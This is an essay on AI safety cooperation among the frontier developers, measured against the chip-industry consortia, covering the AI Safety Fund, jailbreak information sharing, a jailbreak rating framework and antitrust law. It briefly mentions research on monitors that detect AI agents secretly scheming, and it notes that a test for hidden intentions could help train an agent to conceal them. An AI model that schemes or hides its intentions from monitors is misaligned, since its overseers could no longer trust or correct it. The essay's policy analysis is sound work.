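This approach could make money for taxpayers. In a separate deal over factory subsidies, the government took Intel shares worth $8.9 billion in 2025, and they were worth about $44.6 billion by July 2026. The approach may also produce results sooner than a new laboratory would. But the center is a consortium mostly in name. NIST's own staff compared the approach to venture capital, and an investor in separate companies has little reason to make them share what they learn.

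### The institute that SRC lost

SRC's long record and industry base did not protect it from the same sponsor. In November 2024 the Commerce Department chose SRC to run the digital-twin institute, and in January 2025 it formally awarded the $285 million. NIST said the total investment would exceed $1 billion, so other partners were expected to contribute more than twice as much as the federal government. SRC signed up more than 100 companies and academic institutions, planned seven regional hubs and began inviting research proposals.

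The department ended the award in December 2025 under a clause that let it terminate for convenience. It did not claim this time that the arrangement was illegal. Officials told GAO that the institute did not fit the administration's priorities. A spokesperson for the institute said the government had told the institute that it had met all its performance targets, according to Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled*.

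The department used the clause in SRC's agreement and declared Natcast's agreement, which had no such clause, void. Contract terms therefore gave neither body much protection once the government changed its mind.

The institute closed in February 2026, even though most of its planned money was to come from sources other than the federal government, and SRC laid off more than two thirds of its employees. Most of SEMATECH's members had also been unwilling to make up a federal cut in 1992. Companies may promise a great deal to a joint project while the government is paying and still be unwilling to fund it alone.

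Two Democratic members of Congress wrote to NIST that the decision would make companies and universities reluctant to work with the agency again (Lofgren and Stevens 2025). They had a political interest in criticising the administration, but a former Commerce official who had worked on Natcast made the same prediction. The official told Zhang that companies had spent years helping to plan the center and that many would now decide not to engage.

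### SPARC

SRC continued because its members were still paying for university research. In 2026 it launched the industry-led SPARC, with 21 projects and more than $13 million. LaPedus reports that the projects address priorities chosen by SRC's members and range from new transistors to ways of combining several chips in one package. According to Tel Aviv University, SRC asked for early-stage research in analog circuits, packaging, and manufacturing and devices for the next round.

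Purdue, the lead university in the cancelled institute, now leads a team of five universities with a $4.05 million SPARC award, close to a third of the first round's funding. Purdue is also building its own packaging consortium, which held its first workshop in October 2026.

SPARC is much less vulnerable to a decision by one member or one government than the bodies that failed. If twenty companies shared its cost equally and one left, the others would each pay about 5 percent more. The tradeoff is that SPARC is small. The $825 million that Natcast had set aside for Albany would have paid for about 60 rounds of SPARC, and university contracts can't replace a shared factory where companies try out new machines.

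## 2023 to 2026: The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund measured against the chip consortia

The companies that build the most capable AI models also have a joint fund for research on the safety of those models, the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum now runs. The fund has raised about $12 million since 2023, a little less than SPARC's first round was worth, and some of the money came from charities.

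### Members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers to the public, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and it does not lobby.

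SEMATECH's $1 million minimum kept small chip makers out. The Frontier Model Forum's main barrier is technical, because a member must be able to build or deploy a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum's *Membership* page also lists three other requirements: a company must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and commit to at least three years of funding.

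Each member has one seat on the Forum's board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists directors including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and senior policy staff from Google DeepMind and Meta. The Forum's expert working groups are its closest equivalent to SEMATECH's technical boards. The biology group met every two months and informed three of the Forum's papers. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies promised an advisory board drawn from a range of backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the members' board.

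The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal fees in 2025, each paid about $500,000. That is half of what SEMATECH charged its smallest members in 1988, without adjusting for inflation. On that budget the Forum can publish guidance and organise meetings, but it can't do much research of its own.

### The AI Safety Fund

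The four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the total as more than $10 million. The annual report gives it as $12 million but does not specify how much the companies gave. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund at first.

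Meridian first invited particular researchers to apply, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It gave $4 million to 12 of them for work on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, methods for dealing with other dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

The second round was an open competition. Meridian offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project in the AI Safety Fund's request for proposals (*RFP*, 2024) on biosecurity, and up to $500,000 in the fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Projects could last up to a year. More than 100 teams applied, and 11 won a total of about $5.2 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

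The average grant in that round was about $470,000 for a year or less, while one of SRC's packaging contracts pays up to $105,000 a year for three years. The fund therefore gives a research team more money over a much shorter time.

It was also slow. Applications closed in January 2025, but the winners had to wait until November. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The two rounds total $9.2 million, so at most $2.8 million of the $12 million remained, and probably less after Meridian's costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped" projects that tackle urgent obstacles to safety research.

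### The fund beside SRC and SEMATECH

| | SRC | SEMATECH | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | members' engineers, by vote | members, through technical boards | Meridian, then the Forum |
| Money per year | a little over $60 million (2024) | about $200 million (early 1990s) | about $4 million in grants |
| Staff lent by members | a few, in some programmes | about 220 in the early years | no scheme |
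| Company liaisons on projects | yes | yes, mostly the lent staff | none in the published terms |
| Access to members' systems | some samples and equipment | two members' chip processes, and tests in members' factories | models already released |
| Shared facilities | university laboratories | a factory in Austin | none |
| Rights to results | free licence for every member | free licences, and first call on new machines | open release preferred |
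| Hiring of students | a main purpose | not a purpose | not a purpose |
| Evidence that members used a result | a general account, with no named technology | members' reports and equipment orders | one test, in several developers' safety checks |

Meridian had far more independence from the companies than the managers of SRC's programmes do. It told applicants that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not lose anyone a grant. This protects researchers from some of the pressures that narrowed academic work on chips, because a professor with a finding that embarrasses Google can still apply. But SRC's engineers vote for a project partly because their own company wants the answer, whereas Meridian's evaluators considered whether a result could work in practice without requiring that any developer want it.

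The fund is probably less independent now that the Forum manages it. The Forum answers to a board of its member companies' employees, and four of its six members founded the fund. Its plan to pay for urgent, narrow projects also looks closer to SRC's list of needs than Meridian's open calls did. That may make the results more useful to the companies and leave researchers less room to choose their own questions.

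Meridian also limited first-round grants to research on deployed models, which the public could already use, and it repeated the rule in its call for work on AI agents. Under a similar rule, a chip project could have examined a finished chip but not the factory. One second-round grant went to Apollo Research, a safety organisation, for "black box" monitors that look for signs that an AI agent is secretly scheming. These monitors need only the agent's visible behaviour, so the rule hardly restricts Apollo's work. A researcher who wanted to know at what stage of training the scheming began would need the developer's help.

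The fund trains few people for its members to hire. Four of the 11 second-round grantees are universities (Caltech, Illinois, Toronto and Morgan State), and the rest are companies and research organisations. A grant of a year or less is also too short to fund a doctorate.

### What became of the grants

The fund's best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with its support. The test measures how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus laboratory work, knowledge useful to both medical researchers and people who want to cause harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, it has 322 questions, some with original photographs, and was completed in early 2025.

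Anthropic soon added the test to its own checks. When it releases a model, it publishes a "system card" that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it has run. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the virology test among the biological evaluations in one of these cards. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to credit another organisation's help with its virology evaluation. The correction shows that the test was still in use more than a year after SecureBio finished it.

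The Forum seems to have helped spread the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", as quoted in *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks AI models' scores.

SecureBio also ran the virology test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it was one of four knowledge tests, and OpenAI provided access with the model's filters for dangerous biological questions switched off. OpenAI arranged this directly with SecureBio, so the fund's rule about released models did not apply. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the organisation's year, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk frameworks. Mueller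 and Donoughe run SecureBio and have an interest in the count, but anyone can check it against the developers' public documents.

This is a better record of use than SRC could show in 2011, although SRC had spent far more. The comparison slightly favors the fund, because AI developers publish the names of the safety tests they run, while chip makers rarely reveal where a manufacturing step came from. SecureBio also had other funders and might have built the test without the Forum's help.

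The test didn't need liaisons or lent engineers to reach the companies. A company can run a finished set of questions without having taken part in the work, much as chipmakers could use the improved machines that SEMATECH's suppliers sold. SecureBio has also begun to license its evaluations to several developers, which makes its position similar to an equipment supplier's. A new way of training a model to be safer would probably be harder to pass on, because a company would have to fit it into a process that it keeps secret.

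xAI got the use of SecureBio's work without belonging to the Forum. For a product this would be free riding, and the members might resent it. For a safety test it is mostly good news, since a dangerous model can harm the public whoever built it. It does weaken the reason to pay, though, as in the earlier example of ten firms and a project that leaks.

Developers don't always run the same version of the virology test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score for only the questions without images, 107 of the 279 it counted, and says that the result should not stand for the whole test. Anyone comparing two developers' scores therefore has to check which version each one used. SEMATECH's suppliers faced a similar problem until its members agreed on one method for qualifying a machine.

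The virology test may also not stay useful for long. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on it to scoring comfortably above them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the three most common biological tests and found that models were already close to top marks on the other two. A fund that takes ten months to choose its grantees and then gives them a year will often be paying for tests of models that have since been replaced. Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how much a high score on such tests adds to real-world danger.

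Another grant, to the research company Nemesys Insights, has produced less public work. Nemesys used the money to write about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone use bacteria as a weapon. In June 2025 the Forum said that the prompts and the research papers would appear after a review of whether publishing them was dangerous, and its annual report in December still called them "forthcoming". The review is sensible, but it delays results that companies would need to see before they could use them. Nemesys has since won a second grant from the fund, and SecureBio has announced that the two organizations belong to a group that will supply biological tests to the European Commission. The Commission may therefore end up using more of the fund's research than some of the companies that paid for it.

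Together with the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio, the Forum has also directly funded a laboratory study in which beginners attempt a multi-step biological procedure, one group with an AI model and the other with only the internet. The study bears on the question that Mueller and Donoughe left open, because it measures what people can do with a model's help. An independent board of biosafety and security experts reviews the results before publication and decides when others can see them.

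The other second-round projects began around the end of 2025 and could run for a year, so it is too early to judge them.

### One percent of sales

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. Under SEMATECH's 1 percent rule, the company would owe $170 million for that quarter, about 14 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total since 2023. Four such quarters would bring in $680 million, more than SEMATECH's yearly budget even after adjusting for inflation.

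Under SEMATECH's dues formula, Anthropic would have owed $680 million for the year without the cap and $15 million with it, or roughly $40 million in today's money. Dues reached the cap at $1.5 billion in revenue, which Anthropic took in about every eight days.

Neither the cap nor the 1 percent rule is quite right as a guide to what AI developers should pay. The cap was a share of SEMATECH's budget, so it would be higher in a consortium with a bigger budget. The 1 percent rule suited chip makers, whose sales were nearly all of chips, but for Google or Amazon it would also count sales of advertising or groceries. AI revenue also changes so quickly that payments tied to it would vary greatly from one year to the next. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and 1 percent of that is $14 million.

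If each of the Forum's six members paid even the lower figure, $15 million a year, the Forum would have $90 million a year, about 20 times what the AI Safety Fund has awarded in an average year.

But developers also pay their own safety staff to test each model before release and work on training methods. They probably spend far more on these people than on the fund, since $12 million would not pay even a modest team for long. Chip makers had their own research too, but SEMATECH's dues were large compared with what they had been spending on manufacturing research. Making the same comparison for AI safety would require knowing what the companies spend in-house, and they might disagree about what to count, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research but also improves the product.

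Some developers also support outside research without the Forum. According to the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI put £5.6 million into a £27 million fund for alignment research. OpenAI's contribution is more than half of what the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its donors. Safety research can also be cheaper than chip research, since writing a set of test questions takes mainly experts' time and doesn't require a factory.

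With these allowances, the gap is smaller than $170 million against $12 million but still large. SEMATECH's members put enough money and people into their joint work to affect what their suppliers built, while the AI Safety Fund is the size of a small research charity.

### Sharing warnings

The Forum's members have gone further in sharing information than in sharing money. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about attempts to break into or tamper with their models, model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and weaknesses such as ways of getting past the safeguards.

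The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of "jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Forum said this had helped the companies make their models safer, and that its procedures protected their intellectual property and complied with antitrust law. Members had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve both good and bad ends. The Forum next wanted to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

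Jailbreaks are a good subject for rivals to share information about. A trick that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a warning is useful to everyone, and few customers choose a chatbot for its resistance to obscure attacks. The company that shares suffers some embarrassment and may reveal something about how its safeguards work. Exchanges about jailbreaks also don't involve prices or sales, which worry antitrust authorities most.

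Outsiders can't easily judge how well the agreement works. The Forum does not publish the number of warnings shared or any example of a company fixing a fault because of one. Sharing is voluntary, so a member could read everyone else's warnings and send few of its own, and only the members would notice. By contrast, government auditors asked SEMATECH's members what they had gained. The Forum has a good reason to publish less, because attacks on AI models need more secrecy than most of what SEMATECH's members shared, but this means the main evidence of the agreement's success comes from the Forum itself.

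The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (May 2026) argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are separate tools, and that confusing them makes each work badly. The distinction is fair, because companies will tell rivals things in confidence that they would not put in a report to a regulator, and a regulator can't rely on voluntary reports.

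### A common scale for safeguard failures

The Forum's method for rating jailbreaks is its closest equivalent to the chip industry's shared standards. Some jailbreaks give a user a little information that is easy to find elsewhere, while others could give a criminal real help with a cyberattack. Without a common method, two companies can rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time fixing the less serious ones.

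Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in early July 2026, after working on it with partners, and asked others for comments (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). In November the Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework, for jailbreaks that matter to cybersecurity. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find, then combine the scores into a tier (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the framework to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

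These four categories closely match those in Anthropic's draft, so the Forum probably built on it. If so, one member's proposal became a joint document in about four months. That is fast compared with the two years the 300mm consortia took to agree on a joint test, but a document is easier to agree on, and the Forum's members are all American companies that already met regularly.

Agreement was also easier because the scale commits companies to very little. It gives them common terms for describing how bad a failure is, but it doesn't oblige them to fix a serious one by a certain date or hold back a model that has one. The carrier standard for 300mm wafers had more force because chip makers could refuse to buy machines that didn't meet it, whereas nobody has yet said they will refuse to buy an AI model because of its jailbreak ratings.

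Companies could still disagree once they apply it to their own products. In Anthropic's draft, assessors compare what a jailbreak offers an attacker with the tools already available. The same technique would therefore score higher on the most capable model than on a weaker one, and its score would fall as other tools caught up. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but a company with the leading model will have to report severe failures more often than a company a year behind.

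Senior staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework in the Forum's announcement. Nobody from Meta did, though that may not be significant. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, companies using the scale could still disagree about which failures to fix first.

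## 2025 and 2026: Could a consortium produce safety methods that all rival AI developers adopt?

The Frontier Model Forum's members share warnings, a rating scale and a small research fund, but none of these obliges a developer to change how it trains or releases a model. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. A consortium to develop safety methods they could all use would be one of the less drastic responses to that concern.

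### The case for a consortium

Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that commercial pressure could lead every developer to cut corners on safety, whatever they promise in public. A company that spends two extra months making a model safe may lose customers to one that doesn't, while most of the benefit of that work goes to other people.

The economics of joint research favour cooperation on safety methods. A better way to detect deception in a model helps every developer that learns of it, and it takes few customers from any of them. In the two-firm model, when spillover is high, firms that set their research budgets together do more research than firms that set them separately. Only about half a dozen companies would need to join, so each could see that the project might collapse without it. An accident at one company could also bring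 public anger and new regulation on the others, so each has a reason to care how its rivals test their models.

Pooling tests would also catch more faults, because one company's tests can catch faults that another's miss. Suppose four companies each have a test for the same dangerous behaviour, and each test misses it 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all four tests miss it only 0.16 percent of the time (0.2^4). A single shared test that missed it 10 percent of the time would be better than any one of the four, but much worse than the four together. The suppliers of 300mm wafer machines lost money in a similar way, by all relying on the same date. A consortium would therefore do better to pool many tests than to agree on one.

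### What rivals could share

Whether research counts as precompetitive for AI developers depends on what each would have to reveal and whether its rivals could use that to sell a better model. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Safety work | What a member reveals | Help to a rival's product | Fit for a consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | little, if an outsider runs them | low | good |
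| Reports of incidents and near misses | its own failures | low | good, if reports stay confidential |
| Methods for auditing a developer | how it checks its own work | low | good |
| Protecting models from theft | part of its security | low | good, with care |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | how its safeguards work | moderate | partial |
| Ways of training a model to behave well | training methods and data | high | poor |

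Training methods are the hardest to share because the same technique can make a model both safer and more useful. In 2017, partly with safety in mind, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn its language models into ChatGPT. Felstead includes alignment methods among the things developers could share. The public would probably benefit if they did, but a company is unlikely to give a rival the details of a method that also improves its product.

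Tests are easier to share, but sharing them still has risks. A developer that has the questions can train its model on them, either deliberately or because they end up in its training data, and a high score then means little. Developers could also use a test for hidden intentions to train an AI agent that hides its intentions better. Both problems are smaller if an outside body keeps the questions and runs the tests.

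In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simpler arrangement, in which each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have kept to public models for fear that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators. They may also have been unwilling to show a rival an unfinished product. The exercise showed that two direct competitors could examine each other's models, but it did not commit either to adopting the other's tests.

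### How a method would get into use

SEMATECH's members could adopt much of its work by buying a supplier's improved machines. AI developers write most of their own training software, so they would have to implement a new training method themselves.

AI developers share a few suppliers besides testing organisations such as SecureBio. Nvidia supplies chips to most of the industry, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other developers. If a consortium found a better way to stop thieves copying a model, the chip and cloud companies could build it into what they sell, and developers could adopt it much as chip makers adopted a better etching machine. Protection against theft is therefore one of the best subjects for a consortium, although it doesn't change how the model behaves.

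Other methods would depend on people to spread them. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, ABC News reports. SEMATECH's member companies sent staff to work at the consortium, whereas these evaluators would be outsiders working at the developers. An evaluator working at two developers might notice that one has a better safety check, but confidentiality would probably prevent the evaluator from passing on the details. An engineer lent to a consortium, however, could take back to their company anything the consortium itself had developed.

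### Who pays for adoption

Using a safety method can cost far more than inventing it. If a developer spends $10 billion a year running its models, a monitor that checks every answer and adds 3 percent to that bill costs $300 million a year, 25 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023.

The developer may also lose customers if the method makes its model slower or more likely to refuse a request. Suppose two developers each earn 100. The method costs 4 to run, and a developer that uses it alone loses 6 in sales to its rival. Each developer that uses the method also saves each company 3, because an accident at either company would hurt the whole industry. The table gives one developer's profit.

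| | Rival uses the method | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses the method | 102 | 93 |
| Developer doesn't | 109 | 100 |

A developer earns 7 more by not using the method, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go without it and earn 100 each, although they would each earn 102 if both used it. The cost of the research does not affect this choice, so a consortium that gave the method away would not change it. Both developers would use the method if customers, insurers or the law imposed a penalty of more than 7 for going without it.

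A common requirement to adopt a safety method would cost developers fairly little, but only if no important competitor stays outside it. Fierce price competition passes most of a shared cost on to customers, just as it passes on a shared saving. But a company that offers a free downloadable model without the safeguard could take some of the developers' customers.

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab shows what developers currently prefer to contribute. On 24 October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. Only the government's £100 million is new public money. The rest is help in kind, according to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI will give £100 million in computing power and model credits, plus access to its models through its biodefence programme.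 Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, and Google DeepMind will join research projects.

Credits are useful to researchers who need to run a model thousands of times. They also cost a company less than their face value if they are valued at the price customers pay. But they can't be used to pay salaries, and they steer researchers towards the models of the companies that gave them.

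The lab will be an independent non-profit. The government says its first two tasks will be finding new biological threats early and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. The announcement didn't name a director or give a start date, so it's unclear who will choose the individual projects or how much say the companies will have. The lab will mostly use AI to defend against disease, which doesn't require developers to change their own models. The lab is therefore better evidence that rivals will support the same institution than that they will adopt the same safety methods.

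### Keeping pace with new models

At the AI Safety Fund's pace, research can take 22 months from application to result. A developer that releases a major model every four months would release five in that time. SRC could run three-year projects because its members expected to wait about ten years for a product.

A fixed set of test questions becomes useless once every model gets them right, but a procedure for writing new questions and checking them with experts can serve for many model releases. Similarly, suppliers could use SEMATECH's common method for qualifying machines on each new machine. The virology test falls in between, since Anthropic kept using it after Claude had outscored world-class experts.

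A consortium could also start earlier by listing the dangerous abilities that developers expect soon and that nobody can test for, much as the chip roadmap marked in red the targets that nobody knew how to meet. But a dated list would show rivals what each company expected to build, and agreeing on the dates might look like a plan to control releases. SEMATECH's blind benchmarking suggests that a neutral office could avoid the first problem by collecting each developer's private forecast and publishing only a combined one.

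To move quickly, the consortium would also have to spend money before it knew exactly what it wanted. A standing team can start on a new problem within days, while a grant competition needs a call for proposals, a deadline and a review panel. Meridian's process was probably slow partly because the fund had a small staff, but a consortium that relied only on competitions would have trouble keeping up.

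### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Since the summer of 2026, the leading developers have put more visible effort into a standards body than into joint research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July (Deutscher 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). In September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing the idea before Amodei called publicly for coordination on testing and auditing.

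The three companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The companies then went ahead on their own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

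The authority would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest account of what remains unsettled. The companies had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. They expected to leave Meta and many makers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though a more capable model could bring those companies in later. Some people feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers with no say in the rules.

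A research consortium produces knowledge that its members may use or ignore, while a standards body decides what counts as good enough. SEMATECH could help a member find out why its machines stood idle but couldn't stop that member from selling chips. Standards also depend on research, because a standards body can't certify auditors until someone has worked out how to audit a model. The 300mm consortia did research and set standards, and their standards were adopted because their members bought most of the machines.

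US law requires nearly all firms that trade securities with the American public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, which can fine members or bar people from the business. The AI companies have not explained what enforcement powers their authority would have. If membership is voluntary, a developer that fails a test could leave, and the authority would be closer to a stricter version of the Forum than to FINRA.

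On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump, titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

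Zuckerberg signed this accord after reportedly opposing the standards body. One explanation is that a company can choose its own auditor but would have to write common rules with its rivals. Another is that he would accept voluntary promises but not new regulation. The accord could still give a standards authority useful work. Six companies now need auditors, and unless someone sets a common standard, a clean report from one auditor may mean much less than one from another.

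### Joint research and joint slowdowns under antitrust law

Amodei's essay asked for both "common safety standards" and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". American antitrust law treats them very differently.

Joint research is the easier case. The 1984 law on research ventures covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify under it.

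The law's 2004 extension to standards bodies covers organisations that write voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, with a right of appeal. The planned authority might not qualify if the three companies running it kept competitors out of rule-making.

The law does not protect agreements to restrict output, which courts usually treat as illegal per se. An agreement to delay a model could be one. Felstead works through a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause:

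- A developer that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, has made no agreement and runs little risk.
- Developers that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk.
- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when a rival's model fails, a court may still see a joint restriction. An independent auditor and objective tests would give them a better defence.
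- Developers that pause because a law requires it do not break antitrust law.

Felstead's proposals address this gap. Congress could amend the 1984 law to allow temporary limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk and are open to review. It could also copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyberthreats. Even without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add safe harbours for safety research. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it comments on a specific plan in advance.

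In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. Similar statements by several executives are not by themselves an agreement, so the subscribers would need stronger evidence. They would look for evidence such as records of joint talks about release dates, which is a good reason to keep that subject out of a research consortium.

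Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities, but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The alleged "Smog Project" of the American car makers is an example. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it led to unsafe work. The Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

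The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many answered, so "most" is hard to interpret. But the question was about slowing releases, the hardest case, and even there few wanted Congress to intervene. Existing law probably allows developers to share tests, lend staff and do joint research on auditing. Antitrust law is a weak excuse for staying out of that kind of work, though a fairly strong one for refusing a joint pause.

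### A possible design

The following design is an inference from the record of the chip consortia and the AI efforts so far, not a plan by any company or government. It assumes that six developers join, and its amounts and thresholds are judgements.

| Part | Rule | Sign of failure after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | $25 million a year from each developer, at least $15 million of it in cash, for three years | a member leaves, or pays mostly in credits |
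| Public money | up to $50 million a year, for questions that a public funder chooses | the developers decide how to spend it |
| Lent staff | ten people from each developer for a year, from teams that train or test models | more than a quarter don't return to such a team |
| Test facility | permanent staff test every major model before release, with questions no developer has seen | it tests fewer than three quarters of members' major models |
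| Adoption | each member uses an approved method in its next major release or publishes its reason for not doing so | fewer than four members use at least two methods they lacked at the start |

The members' $150 million and the public $50 million would give the consortium $200 million a year, the same as SEMATECH's budget in the early 1990s before adjusting for inflation. Dues should be the easiest part of the plan, since Anthropic now takes in $25 million in a little over three hours. If dues were equal, no member could claim the right to run the consortium because it paid more, and the companies wouldn't have to argue over which revenue counts as AI revenue. Equal dues would also shut out smaller developers, who would need a cheaper membership, as GAO once suggested for SEMATECH.

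The public funder's quarter share is meant to pay for research that the developers' engineers find unpromising or unwelcome, as DARPA's money did in chip research. The share would be kept small so that the consortium could survive if the government withdrew, which Natcast could not do.

Engineers on loan from members would stay for one year instead of SEMATECH's usual two, because two years away from a leading developer would leave them badly out of date. They would work on tests, audit methods and protection against theft, then return to teams that could use what they had learned. A member might send people it could easily spare, so the consortium's managers would need the right to refuse candidates. The managers would probably have to use that right, since developers compete hard for the same few researchers.

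The permanent staff would run the test facility because a developer is unlikely to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. The staff would give a model's results to its developer and warn the other members only about faults that might affect their models too. No member would learn another's release date from the facility. Each developer would decide alone whether to release its model, so the consortium would avoid agreements on output. This is also the design's biggest weakness, because a developer could release a model that had failed a test.

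The duty to adopt would be only a little stronger. The permanent staff would first have to show that a method worked on at least two members' models, and then a majority of members would have to approve it. A member that rejected the method would have to explain why in public. In the two-developer example, that embarrassment would have to lower a developer's payoff by more than 7 to change the outcome, and for an expensive method it probably wouldn't. The duty might be enough to get members to adopt a cheap test or an audit procedure. For a costly monitor, a law or a large customer would have to require it, and the White House accord leaves open turning its voluntary steps into legislation.

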